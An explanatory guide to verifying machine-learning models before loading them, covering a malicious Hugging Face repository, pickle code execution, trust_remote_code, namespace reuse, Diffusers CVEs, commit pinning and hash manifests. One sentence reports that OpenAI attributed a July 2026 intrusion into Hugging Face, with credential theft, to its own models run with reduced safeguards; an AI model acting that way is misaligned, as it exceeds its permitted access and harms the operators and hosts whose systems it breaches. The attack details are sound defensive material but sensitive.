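# Verifying machine-learning models before loading them: hashes, signatures, internal copies and network isolation

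## What a model download contains and how it can be attacked

Training a large machine-learning model is expensive, so many organisations download one that somebody else has trained from a hub, a public service that stores and distributes models. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), counted about 2.1 million models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. The machine that loads a model often holds passwords, private data and a connection to the company's network. Verifying a model before loading it means checking that it is the intended version, that its files have not changed and that a known party vouches for it. It also means limiting what the model can reach once it runs.

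On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated openai/privacy-filter, a model that OpenAI had released in April to find and redact personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The fake copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the instructions differed only in telling users to copy the repository to their machine and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

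The loader began with a dummy model class, fake training output and an invented dataset as decoys. It then called `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which did no verification despite its name. The function disabled the check of a web server's identity, decoded a hidden address on JSON Keeper (a public site for sharing snippets of text), fetched a command from there and passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command shell. That command downloaded a script, which requested administrator rights, exempted its next download from Microsoft Defender and launched an infostealer that collected browser passwords, session cookies, Discord tokens and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attackers. On Linux and macOS, the PowerShell call failed without a message.

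Because the harmful command was hosted on JSON Keeper, the attackers could replace it at any time without changing the repository. The attack also did not require the software that normally loads models, or any weakness in it, because the victims ran the script themselves.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks that somebody almost certainly inflated both numbers. Its published evidence concerns the likes, 657 of which came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns: a first and last name with three digits, or an adjective and a noun with four. HiddenLayer gave no count of infected machines, so the download figure is a poor guide to the damage. It also found six repositories under another account, uploaded on 24 April with nearly the same loader and with names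 that borrowed from DeepSeek, Qwen and other popular models. Infosecurity Magazine passed on the advice that anyone who had run the script on Windows should treat the whole machine as compromised, wipe it, and replace every credential stored on it.

### The files in a repository

A model repository is a folder under version control, and the weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) are only part of it. Every file that the model needs in order to run is a model artefact. A typical language model comes with most of these:

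| File | What it is for | Can it run code during loading? |
|---|---|---|
| `README.md` | Model card and instructions for people | No, unless a person follows the instructions |
| `config.json` | Number of layers, vocabulary size, type of model | No, but it selects the code that runs |
| `model-00001-of-00006.safetensors` and so on | Weights, in several pieces called shards | No |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | List of which shard holds which weights | No |
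| `pytorch_model.bin` | Weights in the older pickle format | Yes |
| Tokenizer files | Rules for cutting text into the units the model reads | Only if the repository adds its own tokenizer code |
| Chat template | Pattern that turns a conversation into one text | No Python, but it shapes every prompt |
| `modeling_*.py`, `configuration_*.py`, `tokenization_*.py` | Custom code for the model | Yes, if the user allows it |

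The weights usually take up nearly all the space in a model download. In the example in Hugging Face's *Loading models*, they fill six shards totaling about 29 gigabytes. The other files determine which code handles the weights and what text the model receives. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) therefore treats packaging as a separate security boundary, where tokenizer files and loading code need as much trust as the weights.

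### An ordinary load, step by step

Most Python users load a model with one line, a call to `from_pretrained` in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A good deal happens behind it.

1. The library turns a name, such as google/gemma-7b, into a version. Unless the caller asks for a particular `revision`, it takes the branch called "main", which means whatever the producer has put there most recently.
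2. It downloads the files and keeps them in a cache, a store of earlier downloads for reuse.
3. It reads `config.json` and picks the matching model class. For a standard architecture the class is part of Transformers and already on the machine. For a custom one it is in the repository's Python files, and the library has to import them. **Code from the repository can run here**, since importing a Python file executes it.
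4. It builds the skeleton of the model, with all the layers in place and no trained values in them.
5. It fills the skeleton with weights. It takes safetensors files if the repository has them and otherwise falls back on pickle. **With a pickle file, code can run here.**
6. It loads the tokenizer, often through a separate call. **Custom tokenizer code can run here.**
7. The model starts to produce text. A repository may supply its own procedure for this too, in a file called `generate.py`, and **that code can run here**.

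All such code runs with the permissions of the process that loaded the model, so it can read a cloud password if that process can. The Transformers library and every package it depends on also run in that process, and a flaw or planted function in any of them can do harm even if nothing in the model repository is malicious.

### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving an object to a file and rebuilding it later. PyTorch, the leading framework for developing models, adopted it for weights. Python's documentation for the *pickle* module includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

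Pickle files are dangerous by design because each one is a list of instructions for building an object, which Python carries out in order. Each instruction takes any values it needs from a pile called the stack and leaves its result there. Most instructions just add a number or a piece of text. `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` import a function by name and place it on the stack. `REDUCE` takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

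Legitimate files routinely use this mechanism. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor (an array of numbers) whose class registers a function that reads the weights from disk. Python calls that function when it loads the file. But a file can name any function, so an attacker can name `os.system`, which runs a shell command, and supply the command.

A pickle file can only refer to functions that already exist on the machine and cannot carry its own. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows that this restriction offers little protection, because Python's built-in `exec` function runs any text as a program. The demonstration file calls `exec` on a line that prints a taunt, then returns the data the user expected. If the line had stolen a password instead, the load would have looked normal.

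Pickle was still common when Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. About 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, but many of these also held a safetensors copy, which Transformers prefers, so the figure somewhat overstates the exposure. Repositories with only pickle models are a better measure, and they were downloaded over 400 million times a month.

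PyTorch has a restricted reader, the weights-only unpickler, which accepts only functions on a short approved list and has been the default since version 2.6. It helps a lot, but Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15.4%) of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories had at least one model that it refuses to load. Some library maintainers switch it off so that their users' models keep working. The maintainers of Flair, a language-processing library, did so, and Kellas and colleagues had to inspect the library's source code by hand to check that one of its popular models was harmless. Their own tool, PickleBall, derives a separate approved list for each library from that library's code. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test set and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

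Hugging Face designed safetensors to do away with the instructions altogether. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* sets out the layout:

- The first eight bytes give the length of a header.
- The header is JSON, a plain structured text, with the name, number type and shape of each tensor and the positions where its data begins and ends.
- Everything after the header is raw numbers.

The format has no place for a function to call, so the software that reads the file never looks for one. The format also forbids unused gaps in the data, which prevents an attacker from making a file that is also valid as another file type. It limits the header to 100 megabytes to keep an oversized header from exhausting the machine's memory.

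The safetensors library does not check tensor values, so a model trained to misbehave can still be stored in a valid file. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code, but this guarantee does not cover the Python files that come with the weights or the tools used to handle them. When the security firm Trail of Bits (2023) reviewed the library, one of its ten findings was that the utility for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could itself execute an attacker's code, because it has to open the original pickle file.

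### What trust_remote_code controls

A configuration file can describe only models made of standard layers, so researchers who invent a new layer publish Python code with the weights. Transformers runs this code only when the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The default is `False`, and Hugging Face advises changing it only for repositories that users trust and whose code they have read.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. This small share includes models in high demand. The study's example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose release in January 2025 led to many copies and variants.

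Once the setting is on, the repository's code runs without a sandbox and can open any file and contact any server that the user's own programs could. Reading the code first is sound advice but a lot of work. Siddiq and colleagues traced 128,487 Python files in such repositories across five hubs and found that 67,009 could run during loading. Even a user who reads every line in a repository may still run a file from outside it, because the code can download more files. In the Hugging Face portion of the code that could run, the analysis tool Bandit flagged 3,803 places that download something else from the hub in a way it rates as unsafe.

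Turning the setting off blocks repository code only if the library enforces the refusal at every point where code could run. Libraries have failed to do this. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* describes a flaw in Diffusers, a library for diffusion models, that let repository code run even with the setting off.

A "weights" file in pickle format can also act as code, doing anything a Python file can. Hugging Face acknowledged this in version 2.0 of its model-serving software, which converts pickle files only if the operator sets the same flag that permits custom code.

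### Tampered models and poisoned models

A *tampered model* is one whose files somebody changed or replaced after its producer, the person or organisation that made it, released it. A *poisoned model* is already harmful when its producer releases it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known laboratory example, an image classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs but classifies a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. Its trainers had put this trigger into the training data.

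Smith and Ingram use "poisoned" only for manipulation during training. A wider sense that also covers harmful scripts and configuration files is more useful for download controls. If the producer added the harmful content, the files match what the producer released, wherever in the repository that content is.

A *hash*, or digest, is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. In practice, it changes if any byte of the file changes. A user with a trustworthy hash of the original release can therefore detect tampering by comparing hashes, but the comparison does not reveal poisoning that was already in the release.

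Some attacks count as tampering or poisoning depending on which repository the user starts from. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds a payload and uploads the result from another account as an improved version. The copy is a tampered version of the original, but it is also exactly what its uploader released. Open-OSS/privacy-filter worked this way. Comparing it with OpenAI's repository would have exposed the extra instructions, but hashes taken from the fake page would have matched, so for someone who had already chosen that page it was in effect a poisoned model.

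An attacker who has a maintainer's password can upload altered files to the genuine repository. The model has then been tampered with, because the real producer never approved the files, but the upload appears in the public history as an ordinary update under the maintainer's name.

### Where an attacker can act

The first risk comes from the model's producer, who can deliberately publish a harmful model. Even an honest producer can lose control of an account or train on data that somebody else has corrupted.

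The hub holds the files, the page that describes them and any hashes on that page. An intruder with enough access could change all three, and a user who downloaded the altered file would find that it matched the hash on the hub.

The name is the easiest target because the attacker does not have to break into anything. The attacker behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter needed only an account, a copied description and some fake popularity. Plain malicious uploads are also common. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and of others a year later.

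An attacker who controls a proxy or another relay between the hub and the user can substitute files during the transfer. Encrypted connections make this hard, as long as the software checks the server's identity.

After the transfer, the files are stored internally, in a cache on one machine, on a shared disk, or in a *mirror*, an organisation's own managed copy of external models from which its machines download. Anyone who can write to that storage can replace a model without changing the hub's copy, and later loads may run the replacement without using the network. Siddiq and colleagues include both the altered transfer and the altered cache in their threat model, as scenarios rather than incidents they had observed.

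The last place to attack is the loading library. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The test builds of PyTorch depended on a package of that name from PyTorch's own index, but the installer preferred the public one. Smith and Ingram report that the fake package sent out user names, environment variables (where programs often keep credentials) and files from the user's home directory. Checking the model files would not have revealed the attack, because the files were fine. Smith and Ingram also describe a weakness in Keras, another framework. Newer versions have a safe mode, but an attacker can avoid it by supplying a file in an older format, which makes the library fall back on its old, unsafe way of loading.

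### The questions that the controls answer

A model's name on a hub can later point to different files. *Pinning* means requesting one exact version by its commit identifier, the label that the version-control system gives each saved state of a repository.

To check whether a file contains the same bytes as the original, a user computes a fresh hash and compares it with an *expected hash*, a value the user already has reason to trust. A *manifest* extends this check to a whole model by listing every file with its hash. The result holds only as long as nobody can alter a file between the comparison and the load, an interval called the *check-to-use gap*.

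A *signature* is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key or identity approved certain data. *Provenance* is the record of who made a model, from what inputs and by what process, and an *attestation* is a signed statement about a model or a running system. None of these proves that a model behaves well. Hugging Face notes that a signed upload guarantees where a file came from, but not that it is safe.

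*Egress* is traffic that leaves a machine or container. Blocking it limits what hostile code can fetch or send out when the model runs.

Pinning Open-OSS/privacy-filter to one version and checking its files against the hashes on its own page would have confirmed only that loader.py was an exact copy of the published version. Checking who vouched for the file would have led to an account with no connection to OpenAI. On a machine without internet access, the script could not have fetched the command it was written to run.

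## Fixing a model name to one exact version

A name such as google/gemma-7b combines the account that published the model with the title that account gave it. Only one Hugging Face account can hold a given author name at a time. The full name identifies a repository managed by Git, a version-control system. The producer can change the files in that repository at any time, so the name alone doesn't identify one exact version of the model.

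### From a name to a set of files

A branch is a label on one commit, or saved state, of a repository, and Git moves the label forward whenever the producer saves new work to that branch. Loading a model by name alone fetches the newest commit, known as the head, on the branch "main". This branch is the default in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, the reference page for the loading functions.

A commit identifier cannot move in this way, because Git calculates it from the files:

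1. Git computes a hash of every file.
2. For each folder, it writes a list of the names and hashes inside and then hashes the list.
3. It writes a short record with the hash of the top folder, the identifier of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. The hash of that record is the commit identifier, 40 characters long.

If the producer changes one character in `config.json`, the hash of the file changes, then the hash of its folder, then the identifier of the commit. The commit identifier therefore fixes the whole file tree and all the history before it.

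Weights are too large for Git to handle well, so the hub stores them separately and the repository holds a small text file, called a pointer file, in place of each large one. The pointer file gives the real file's size and its hash, computed with the widely used function SHA-256. Because the pointer file is part of the file tree, the commit identifier also fixes the hash and, through it, the weights.

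Git's own identifiers normally use SHA-1, an older and weaker hash function. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, and Git has since added a check for files made by that method. An attacker who used such a method on a model would have to prepare the harmless and harmful versions together, so it is more useful to a dishonest producer than to someone who wants to alter an existing release.

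The `revision` setting accepts a branch, a tag or a commit identifier. Producers often tag releases, but they can later move a tag to another commit, so only a commit identifier ensures that the version doesn't change.

Even with a pinned commit, the user relies on the hub to look up the commit and send the right files until somebody recomputes the hashes. That reliance is a risk because the hub can be broken into. Zaban and Shani (2026) recount in *FaceHugger*, a study for the security company Zafran, how an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's machines in July 2026, collected credentials and reached several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the break-in to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had modified any public model.

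### When somebody else takes over the name

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way to replace the files a model name leads to without breaking into any system, which it calls model namespace reuse. When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anybody can register the old author name. The new owner can then create a repository with the old model's title, and any program that still uses the old name will download the new owner's files.

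How much users notice depends on what the producer did with the model before deleting the account. If the model was deleted with the account, requests for it return a 404 ("not found") error. Programs that need the model stop working, so somebody will probably investigate before an attacker reuses the name.

Transferring a model to another account is more dangerous. Hugging Face lets a producer do this, for example after one company buys another, and redirects requests for the old name to the new one with a 307 response. Programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update them. If the producer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect, and users switch from the genuine model to the attacker's without an outage.

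Unit 42 tried this on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models straight from Hugging Face and puts a green check mark beside some of them, which means only that Google has verified that they can run on Vertex AI. Several of the verified models came from accounts that no longer existed on Hugging Face. Unit 42 registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's server and takes commands from it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, Unit 42 gained access to the container that served it. The container had limited scope within Google's cloud, so this gave Unit 42 a foothold but not control of the customer's account.

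The same steps worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where Unit 42 obtained the serving endpoint's permissions, which gave it initial access to the user's Azure environment. Unit 42 removed the backdoors after both demonstrations.

Unit 42 searched GitHub for code that fetches models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether each model's author still existed. Thousands of projects, some of them well known, used a name that an attacker could register. Unit 42 also found such names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation, where few people would think to look. It counted projects that were open to attack but did not estimate how many people run the affected code.

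Other model catalogues copy models from Hugging Face, so the problem affects them too. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, offers thousands of models that originated there, and Unit 42 found that several had reusable names. A user could therefore receive an attacker's model without ever visiting Hugging Face.

Unit 42 reported the issue to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. This helps, but a name can still be open to attackers for most of a day between scans, and if the scan looks only for missing authors, it would miss a name that an attacker had already registered. Unit 42 does not say whether Google's scan covers that case. Microsoft and Hugging Face were also notified, but SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google,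 Microsoft Products* reports a countermeasure only from Google.

A pin protects anyone who recorded the commit while the original producer still held the name. If an attacker later takes over the name, their new repository does not contain that commit, so the load fails. If the attacker copies the original repository with its full history, the commit becomes available again, but it still identifies the original files, so those load instead of the attacker's model.

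Pinning a commit does not protect a team that chooses the model after the takeover, because the team would pin the attacker's commit. For this team the model is in effect poisoned, and the team needs evidence of who the producer is. Customers who pick a model from a cloud catalogue may have nowhere to enter a commit, in which case the platform would have to pin the model for them.

### CVE-2026-45804: a change between two requests

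A repository can also change during a single load, because the library sends several requests to the hub. Until version 0.38.0, the Diffusers library had a flaw of this kind and two others, including the one Rapid7 described. All three let repository code run even with `trust_remote_code` off, and each is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

When a user loads a Diffusers model from the hub, a function called `download` first fetches the configuration file, `model_index.json`, which names the pipeline (the class that runs the parts of the model in the right order). If the configuration points to custom code that the user has not allowed, `download` stops with an error. Otherwise it fetches the remaining files. The library then reads the configuration again from disk and imports any custom code it finds. This second pass did not check whether the user had allowed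 custom code, so code that appeared only then would run without permission.

The first flaw comes from the two separate requests inside `download`, one for the configuration and one for everything else. Without a pin, each request separately looked up the latest commit on main. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026), an advisory in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the attack. The first request fetches a configuration that names a standard pipeline, and the check passes. The attacker then pushes a new commit that adds a file called `pipeline.py` and changes the configuration to point to it. The second request fetches this commit, and the library imports the file without warning the user, who still gets a working model.

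The advisory demonstrates the flaw by having the reader pause the program between the two requests and push the change by hand. A real attacker would have only about 0.5 seconds according to the advisory, or about 0.3 according to Zaban and Shani's later article. That is too short to reliably hit one particular user's download, but an attacker could change a popular repository repeatedly until one of the changes fell between the two requests of somebody's download.

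Only a first download or a forced new one is vulnerable, since a machine with all the expected files in its cache never sends the second request. Suppose that a popular model has 10,000 first downloads a day, spread evenly. A day has 86,400 seconds, so with a 0.3-second interval one change catches, on average:

10,000 × 0.3 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 0.035 downloads

The attacker would need about 29 changes for each victim, so one change an hour would catch fewer than one user a day, and one a minute would catch about 50. If the interval is 0.5 seconds, the attacker would need about 17 changes for each victim. These estimates assume 10,000 first downloads of the model a day. Zaban and Shani report close to 200,000 installations of Diffusers a day, but that figure is for the library, not first downloads of any one model.

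Frequent changes would also attract attention, because anyone whose download begins while the altered version is up gets the normal refusal, with a message that the repository contains custom code. If the attacker leaves that version up for one second each time, about three people will see the message for every one the attack succeeds against. At one change a minute, users of a popular model would see about 170 of these puzzling errors a day.

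According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-45804*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed that the flaw has a published proof of concept and total technical impact, but that attackers could not automate the attack. The attacker must also be able to write to a popular repository, either as its owner or with a stolen account.

**Pinning would have stopped this attack.** With a commit identifier in `revision`, both requests fetch the same content, and the OSV advisory lists this as a limit on the attack. A branch name would not have helped, because a branch, like `main`, can move between the requests. The full advisory shows that the change takes place on the hub, not on the user's disk, as the shorter entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), seems to suggest when it refers to a cached folder that can change.

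### CVE-2026-44827: a file called None.py

The second flaw did not depend on timing. During the second pass, Diffusers built a file name by adding `.py` to the name of the custom pipeline. If the caller had not named one, the name defaulted to Python's empty value, `None`, and the file name became `None.py`. The library then imported any file of that name in the repository. The check in `download` treated `None` as meaning no custom code, so it let the load go ahead.

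NVD's *CVE-2026-44827 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that the victim only had to call `from_pretrained` on the repository. The file has to define a pipeline class, or the load fails with an error. Zaban and Shani's example meets this requirement by taking a standard pipeline from Diffusers and giving it the expected name, with the attacker's code below it. The model then works normally and the configuration needs no change, so the file itself is the only visible sign of the attack.

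**Pinning a commit protects a user from `None.py` only if the attacker added the file after that commit.** If the pinned commit already contains the file, the user will get the same harmful file with every download.

### CVE-2026-44513: code from a second repository or a local folder

The third entry covers three variants, which a GitHub user called Vancir reported. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) traces them to the same mistake, a check inside `download` instead of at the point where the library imports code:

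- The user loads a model from one repository and names a second repository as the source of the pipeline. The check looked for the pipeline file in the first repository, did not find it there and let the load continue. The library then ran the file from the second.
- The user loads the model from a folder on disk and takes the pipeline from a repository on the hub. Loading from disk never calls `download`, so no check took place.
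- The user loads everything from a folder on disk, and the configuration refers to a Python file in that folder, such as `unet/my_unet_model.py`. Again no check took place, and the file ran.

The advisory does not discuss pinning, but the effect of a pin follows from how the attack works. **In the first two variants, pinning the model does not stop the attack**, because the harmful code comes from another repository. Pinning that repository to one commit would at most keep its code from changing, and the code would still run without the user's permission. In the third variant, the files are already on disk, so a pin could have helped only earlier, when somebody downloaded the folder, and only if the harmful file was added after the pinned commit.

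The third variant is a particular problem for careful organisations. Many of them keep private copies of approved models, and loading from a private copy skipped the check.

Version 0.38.0 moved the check into a function that handles every import of custom code, whether the code comes from the hub or from disk. According to OSV, upgrading is the only complete fix. For anyone who can't upgrade yet, OSV suggests searching local folders for unexpected Python files before loading models from them.

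Zaban and Shani give the race condition a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and the other two entries 8.8. The flaw that pinning reliably stops was therefore the hardest to exploit, and a team that had pinned all its models would still have needed the upgrade.

### Pinned weights and unpinned code

Transformers had a related flaw that affected users who had turned on `trust_remote_code`. When the library loads a model, it fetches the configuration first, records which commit it came from, and in most cases uses that commit for the later steps. Zaban and Shani found that some loading routes did not pass the commit to the function that fetches custom Python code, so that function looked up the repository's newest version again. If the producer had pushed a change in the meantime, the user received weights from one commit and code from a newer one.

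The automatic pin may be looser than this for the other files too. According to an answer in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a thread on Hugging Face's user forum, the library uses the noted commit mainly to find files that are already in the cache. If a single file is missing from the cache, the library requests it from the hub at the revision the caller originally gave, and if that was "main", the hub looks up the head again. This is an unofficial reading of the source code, but it gives another reason to set the commit explicitly.

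To exploit the flaw, the owner of a trusted repository could briefly add harmful code, then remove it and delete the commit from the history. As with the Diffusers race, some users would download the code while it was there. Transformers prints a warning that it has fetched a new version of a code file but runs the file anyway, and on a server there is often nobody to read the warning.

This undermines the advice to read custom code before allowing it, since users may read one version and then run another. Zaban and Shani report that Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw, but give no CVE number or corrected version.

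Passing a commit identifier as `revision` fixes the model name to one exact version. Hugging Face recommends this in its guide to loading models, as extra protection against changes to the model's code. The identifier is on the repository's commit history page.

A second setting, `code_revision`, fixes the version of code stored in a different repository from the weights. A configuration file can refer to a class in another repository, so a producer can maintain one copy of the code for several models. The reference includes the repository's name but no commit, so pinning the weights fixes which repository is used, but the code in it can still change.

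| What the caller sets | Weights and configuration | Code in the same repository | Code in a second repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither setting | Follow main | Follows main | Follows main |
| `revision` only | Fixed | Fixed, going by Hugging Face's guide | Follows main |
| `revision` and `code_revision` | Fixed | Fixed, with the same commit in both | Fixed, with a commit from the second repository |

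The entry for `revision` alone with code in the same repository needs some interpretation, because the documentation is not quite consistent. *Auto Classes* gives "main" as the default for `code_revision`. Taken literally, this would leave the code unpinned even when the caller had pinned the model. The guide's example sets only `revision`, though, for the stated purpose of keeping the code from changing. In the function that Zaban and Shani reproduce, `code_revision` is empty by default, as it is in the equivalent function of vLLM, a program for serving language models. An empty value allows the library to apply `revision` to the code as well, which would explain the guide's example. Setting both removes the doubt. For a model whose code is in a second repository, the call looks like this:

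```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "producer/model",
    revision="COMMIT_IN_MODEL_REPOSITORY",
    code_revision="COMMIT_IN_CODE_REPOSITORY",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
```

Each loading call needs its own pin. If a program pins the model but loads the tokenizer by name alone, the tokenizer and its custom code, if any, still come from the current version of the main branch.

A library built on top of Transformers can also remove `code_revision` before it reaches the model's underlying code. In *code_revision problem with ST*, a user of the text-embedding model jina-embeddings-v3 reported that Sentence Transformers did this. This is a single report, and current versions may behave differently. Users can check which versions the library fetched by looking in the cache. According to the forum thread, the cache keeps downloaded files in a `snapshots` folder, with a subfolder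 named after each commit.

### What pinning costs

A pinned model doesn't get its producer's fixes automatically. If the producer corrects a faulty chat template or removes a dangerous pickle file, users who follow main get the correction the next time they download, while users with a pin keep the old files until somebody changes the identifier. Pinning can also prolong an attack. If a team pins an intruder's commit while the intruder controls the producer's account, the team will keep loading that commit after the producer cleans up main, for as long as the hub still has it.

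Pinning a model is still a good choice for most organisations. An organisation that follows main accepts every change from anyone who can write to the repository, immediately and on every machine. In the Diffusers cases, the fix was in the library and required no model changes, so organisations could upgrade the library while keeping their models pinned.

Many organisations also pin their libraries, so they need a way to learn about fixes. Alerts for the Diffusers race came out weeks apart. According to Zaban and Shani, Hugging Face released the fixed version, 0.38.0, on 30 April 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) is dated 20 May, but OSV didn't publish the advisory from the Python package database until 13 July, more than ten weeks after the release. Organisations could have avoided most of the harm from this delay, because the advisory for CVE-2026-44513, published on 7 May, called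 for the same upgrade.

Moving a pin to a newer commit means deciding again whether to trust the model, and comparing the two commits in Git helps with only part of that decision. The comparison shows every changed line in configuration files, chat templates and Python code. For weights, it shows only a new SHA-256 value and perhaps a new size, so a reviewer can tell that the weights have changed but not how the model's behaviour has.

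Unit 42 recommends treating references to models like any other software dependency, with rules and reviews, and scanning code for them, including those in comments and default arguments. The scan finds model names that still lack a pin and lists where the existing pins are, so that they can be revisited.

A pin also stops working if the producer deletes the repository or rewrites its history so that the commit disappears. For sensitive or production systems, Unit 42 therefore recommends scanning and verifying the repository, then copying it to storage that the organisation controls.

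## Checking the files against a known hash

A commit identifier fixes which files the hub should send. To check that those files arrived, a user has to hash each one and compare the result with the expected hash. The usual function is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, written as 64 characters of text. Capitalizing "hello world" as "Hello World" changes the start of its hash from `b94d27b9` to `a591a6d4`.

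### Collisions and second preimages

There are far more possible files than 32-byte hashes, which means that many files must share each hash. The check works only because nobody can find two such files in practice. Cryptographers split this requirement into two properties, which protect against different attackers.

*Second-preimage resistance* means that nobody who has one file can find a different file with the same hash. It blocks an outsider who wants to replace an honest producer's weights, because the replacement would have to match a hash that already exists.

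*Collision resistance* means that nobody can find any two different files with the same hash. Without it, a dishonest producer could make a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash, submit the harmless one for review and later deliver the harmful one. A contributor could do the same if an honest producer published the contributor's file unchanged.

Collisions are easier to find than second preimages because the attacker chooses both files. For an n-bit hash function with no weakness, a second preimage takes about 2^n attempts, while a collision takes only about 2^(n/2) because the attacker can compare each new hash with all the earlier ones. After k attempts there are about k²/2 pairs, and that number reaches 2^n when k is slightly above 2^(n/2).

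| Function | Length of hash | Second preimage by trial and error | Collision by trial and error | Published collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2^128 | 2^64 | Since 2004, now in seconds on an ordinary computer |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 2^160 | 2^80 | Since 2017, at a cost of about 2^63 |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 2^256 | 2^128 | None |

MD5 and SHA-1 are weaker than their length suggests because researchers have found shortcuts to collisions in both. By 2020 they could make two files with different chosen beginnings share a SHA-1 hash, which makes it easier to give the files unrelated contents. Nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either function. An MD5 hash therefore still detects a damaged download and, as far as anyone knows, an outsider's replacement for an honest file, but it doesn't protect against somebody who prepared both the original and the replacement.

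Some model tools still use MD5. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models, had a separate command, *verify download*, that computed MD5 hashes of the model files and compared them with the expected values in a checklist. MD5 is good enough for finding transfer errors, but there is no reason to use it in a new check.

The Hugging Face hub still labels small files with Git's SHA-1 hash, according to a comment in *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*. Configuration files, chat templates and Python code can most easily hide an instruction, and because they are usually small, they usually have this weaker hash. An organisation can avoid the problem by computing a SHA-256 hash for every file itself.

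### Checking a whole model with a manifest

A model consists of many files, so the check needs a manifest with the path and hash of each one. It works like this:

1. Get the manifest from a trusted source. A signature can show that nobody has altered it.
2. Reject any path in the manifest that leads outside the model's folder.
3. List every file that is really in the folder, including hidden files and subfolders.
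4. Compare the two lists, and stop if a file is missing or if there is one that the manifest does not mention.
5. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file, and stop if any result differs from the manifest.
6. Load the model from that folder.

According to Hugging Face's *pypi huggingface-hub 1.31.0*, the notes for a release in September 2026, one of the library's download functions accepted remote file names such as `folder/..\..\outside.txt`. On Windows, a recursive download could write a file outside the folder the user had chosen. The main download functions already refused such names.

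A missing file can be a sign of tampering, because Transformers falls back on a pickle file if it finds no safetensors file. In a repository with both formats, an attacker who can write to the folder could delete `model.safetensors` and put hostile code in `pytorch_model.bin`. A check that skips missing files and covers only the safetensors weights would not detect this.

Extra files matter because some libraries look for particular names, as Diffusers did with `None.py`. If somebody added that file after the reviewers made their manifest, every listed hash would still match. Only comparing the file lists would reveal it.

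Hashing the weights alone leaves most of the repository open. An example download of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* lists 26 files. Eleven contain weights in various formats, 5.6 gigabytes in all, and the other 15 are mostly configuration and tokenizer files. A user who checked only `model.safetensors` would have checked one file out of 26. With the weights intact, an attacker could still:

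- change `config.json` so that it selects custom code, which runs if the user has allowed such code;
- add an instruction to the chat template, which the model would then receive with every conversation;
- swap two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so that the model receives "allow" when the user writes "deny";
- edit the index of shards so that the library takes some of the weights from an added file.

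A manifest also has to include files from elsewhere. If the configuration refers to Python code in a second repository, the reviewers need to download that code and list it too. Models that accept images can also have a separate projector, which converts image data into a form the language model can use. The background service inferd, which runs language models on a local machine, checks the projector's hash with a separate function, so an operator who supplies only the main model's hash leaves the projector unchecked.

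### Where the expected hash comes from

A match proves only that the file is identical to the one used to compute the expected hash. The Linux kernel documentation warns that, in the kernel's own disk checks, the expected hash "should be trusted as there is no other authenticity beyond this point."

The easiest place to find a file's expected hash is the hub page that offers the file. According to Hugging Face's *xet documentation*, which covers the hub's newer storage system, the uploader's software computes the SHA-256 hash during the upload. An intruder who uses a maintainer's password to upload altered weights therefore also supplies a matching hash. The hub could recompute the hash, but that would show only that the upload had arrived intact.

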